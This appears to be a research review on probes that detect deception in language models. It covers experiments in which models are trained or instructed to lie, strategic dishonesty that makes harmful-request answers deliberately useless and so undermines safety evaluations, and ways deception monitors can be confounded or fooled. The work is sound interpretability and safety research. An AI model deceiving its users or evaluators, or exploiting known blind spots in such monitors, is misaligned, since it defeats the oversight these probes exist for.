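Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to tell allies the truth and mislead rivals, until it lied on every rival trial in the test. On those trials, the ally-trained probe at the final layer had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, averaged over three training runs, and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. These results would be expected if the probe was reading the answer the model was about to give, so the low AUROC for the true bit does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

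Jayabahu also trained a probe on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label. This mixed probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same rival trials in all three runs, so the activations still encoded the true bit.

Ally-trained probes didn't always follow the prescribed answer. A Llama model and a Mistral model had learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit, and the ally-trained probes on these models had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. The result can also depend on the system prompt. In another experiment, Jayabahu told Llama 3.1 8B to lie to rivals and trained two probes under different system prompts. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth and the other 0.986.

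### How far the result goes

The comparison between the ally-trained and mixed probes isn't entirely fair, because the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, 700 against roughly 350. About half of the 700 were rival trials labelled with the truth, which a developer monitoring a new model may not have. The result shows that a probe can recover the truth. But Jayabahu didn't compare the probes with equal numbers of training examples, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels.

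The game is also very simple. The prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu had models work out the bit from a rule, such as whether one queue holds fewer items than another. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This suggests the probe was reading something the model had computed. However, no model lied reliably when it had to work out the bit, so the most striking result, a near-zero AUROC on a consistent liar, comes only from the version with a stated bit.

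### Passing both controls

An ally-trained probe would easily pass a shuffled-label control, with an AUROC near 1 on new ally trials, compared with about 0.5 for probes retrained on shuffled labels. The gap would be the same whether the original probe detects the truth or the prescribed answer, because both give the same labels on ally trials.

The probe would also pass a test on chat, because any score can be given a 1% false-positive rate by choosing the right threshold, and the test includes no rival.

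A deception probe can go wrong in the same way. Suppose every training and test response follows an instruction either to be honest or to deceive, and the model always obeys. The labels "the prompt asks for deception" and "the model is lying" then apply to exactly the same responses. A probe that detects only the instruction would flag 1% of chat, where such instructions are rare, and could still catch every lie in the test. It would perform at chance if retrained on shuffled labels. Yet it would miss a model that lies unprompted, and it would flag a model that ignores an instruction to deceive and tells the truth.

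Models don't always obey, and Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two labels agree. If the model lies in a share $h$ of its responses under the honest instruction and a share $d$ under the deceptive one, and the instructions are equally common, the labels agree on a share

$$\frac{(1-h)+d}{2}$$

of the responses. Gemma 2 9B never lied under the honest instruction and always lied under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed every time. Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% and 68.8% of the time, so they agreed on 78.5% of responses. The other 21.5% can show which label a probe follows, if there are enough of them. At 95% agreement, a developer needs about 500 trials to get 25 such responses, and at 99% about 2,500. Calculating the agreement takes no probe and no activations, so it would cost developers very little to report it.

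The training data of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues are an extreme case, because none of the inserted facts is a lie and the labels record only which instruction was given. Jayabahu tried a similar design in the game, using inserted responses that gave no value for the bit. The probe distinguished the two instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.989, but this fell to between 0.66 and 0.95 when the test used new trials and new wordings. None of the responses was a lie, so these figures don't measure lie detection.

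### Holding the instruction fixed

To find out which label a probe has learned, a developer has to test it where the labels disagree. An instruction to deceive and a lie can combine in four ways:

| | The model lies | The model tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to deceive | Most staged deception tests | The model ignores the instruction |
| No such instruction | Spontaneous or trained lies | Ordinary chat |

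Comparing staged lies with ordinary chat covers only the cases where the instruction and the lie are both present or both absent. A matched control adds harmless examples with the same topic, format and instructions as the lies.

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) used a matched control to check their deception probes. They studied models that answer harmful requests with convincing but deliberately useless responses instead of refusing. QwQ-32B, for example, described how to make two chemicals that don't exist. Only an expert would recognise such a fake, so they needed another task whose answers anyone could check.

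They chose school maths problems, which come in a harmless version called UnicornMath and a sinister version called EvilMath. In one UnicornMath problem, Carrie calculates how much waterproof lining she needs for storage compartments on a sailing trip. In the EvilMath version, the numbers are the same but she is smuggling contraband through an airport. The test had three steps:

1. Ask the model the UnicornMath questions and keep those it answers correctly.
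2. Ask the EvilMath versions, with a system prompt that tells the model to answer harmful questions deceptively.
3. Compare the probe's scores on wrong answers, where the model has apparently followed the instruction, with its scores on correct answers, where it has ignored it.

Every response follows the same instruction, so a probe that detects only the instruction can't separate the two groups.

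The probes follow the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and average the token scores over the model's written reasoning and its answer. Panfilov and colleagues set the threshold at zero, the classifier's default cut-off between the honest and deceptive instructions, rather than setting it on chat. For each model, they picked the layer with the highest F1 score (an average of recall and the share of flags that are correct) on EvilMath. They report results on the same responses they used to pick the layer, so the figures are probably a little too good.

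| Model | AUROC | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.96 | 84 of 85 (99%) | 7 of 85 (8%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 25 of 27 (93%) | 15 of 143 (10%) |
| Nemotron-32B | 0.89 | 41 of 52 (79%) | 8 of 106 (8%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.82 | 13 of 18 (72%) | 8 of 153 (5%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 11 of 168 (7%) |
| Nemotron-14B | 0.66 | 8 of 17 (47%) | 19 of 143 (13%) |
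| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 54 of 165 (33%) |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.59 | 4 of 11 (36%) | 15 of 147 (10%) |

(Panfilov and colleagues list 7.69% as the false-positive rate for QwQ-32B, but their other figures show that this is the share of flags that were wrong. The probe flagged 8.2% of the correct answers. The last two columns here are worked out from the same figures.)

On the three largest models, the probes clearly respond to more than the instruction, but they also raise more false alarms on correct EvilMath answers than on everyday text. The probes flagged 2.5% of responses to AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, and 8.2% of correct EvilMath answers for QwQ-32B. The rates were 0.5% and 10.5% for Qwen3-32B, and 4.8% and 7.5% for Nemotron-32B. A developer who had checked the Qwen3-32B probe only on AlpacaEval would expect one false alarm in 200 honest answers, but would get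 about one in ten on EvilMath.

Even with the same instruction, the two groups of answers differ in more than honesty. When a model deceives, its written reasoning often states the plan to do so, and the probe reads that reasoning too. Panfilov and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the same responses from the text alone, and on QwQ-32B its verdicts matched the probe's every time. A probe that detected only talk of deception could therefore have done just as well. The probes gave no useful signal on a model whose written reasoning didn't match what it then did.

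Panfilov and colleagues also trained a copy of QwQ-32B to answer harmful maths questions wrongly without being instructed to. The probe flagged 78 of its 82 wrong answers and 2 of its 39 correct ones. This is good evidence that the probe isn't just detecting the instruction, but it could still be responding to talk of deception, because the training examples included reasoning in which the model decides to deceive.

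The poor results on the smallest models may have a different cause. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each gave only four wrong answers, and GPT-5 didn't identify any of them as deceptive. These answers may be honest mistakes, in which case they were mislabeled and the probe correctly left some of them unflagged.

### Are the labels right?

Wrong labels may be a problem throughout deception research. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception they can confidently label. Labeling a response as strategic deception means making a claim about what the model believes and wants.

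Behaviour that looks strategic may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, and Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about sleeper agents. Researchers can investigate by changing what the model believes about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes, but they have to do this for each behaviour separately.

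Roleplay is another source of doubt. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false reassurance, but surrounded it with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

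A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found Gemini very hard to persuade otherwise. If Gemini really believes that it is Qwen, its claim is false but isn't a lie.

These doubts affect the labels in published datasets. In an early version of Harm Pressure, part of Liars' Bench, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. A wrong answer counts as deceptive if the model answers correctly without this pressure. But Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, so the answer was unlikely to deceive the user.

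Cooney and colleagues also found unreliable labels in Harm Pressure. In their audit, they disputed 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect lie detector would appear to catch only 66% of the lies and to flag 13% of the honest answers, giving it a balanced accuracy of 76.5%.

The perfect detector would look much worse at a strict threshold. Suppose the developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of the answers labelled honest. Lies make up 13% of those answers, and the detector scores them all above the truly honest ones, so it flags only about one in 13 of these lies. If the correctly labelled lies have similar scores, the detector appears to catch about 5% of the lies in the dataset. Few labels in everyday chat are in doubt, so with a threshold set on chat, the detector could still reach its 66%.

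Smith and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels and find that none is enough. Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false, whatever its intent, but they would still need to establish what it believes. They could also rely on the model's written reasoning, as long as models state their plans there. As on EvilMath, though, every response labelled deceptive would then contain talk of deception, so the test couldn't show whether a detector works without it.

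Training a model to hold a belief and hide it doesn't solve the problem either, because researchers have to check that the training worked. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test models whose lies they can already detect in some setting. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

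Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can yet test whether existing probes work on strategic deception, not that the probes would fail. They think agents may provide clearer cases, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. The problem is also smaller for a developer who, like Zhang and colleagues, cares about false reports rather than intent.

### Reading a property without using it

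Neither a false-positive rate nor a random-label control can show whether the model uses the information the probe reads, because neither involves changing the activations. A probe that reads information the model doesn't use can still flag deception or harmful intent, but further training might change the model's behaviour without changing the probe's output.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether a statement was true, and used a probe that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of learned features, once by how closely each feature lined up with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features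 were in the top 100 of both rankings.

They then removed parts of the activations at one layer and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| Removed from the activations | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's weights | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The probe's direction affects the answers, but the features closest to its weights account for only about a third of the effect. Removing features didn't make the model honest. In one run that removed the features high in both rankings, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results come mainly from one model and one layer.

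Jayabahu found a wider gap between how accurately a probe reads a model and how much its direction influences the model's answers. On the Gemma model that lied to every rival, the mixed probe could read the true bit perfectly, but adding its direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Stronger steering changed many answers on a Qwen model. Panfilov and colleagues' deception probe had much more influence on QwQ-32B, where adding or subtracting its direction moved the share of wrong EvilMath answers as high as 96% and as low as 5%.
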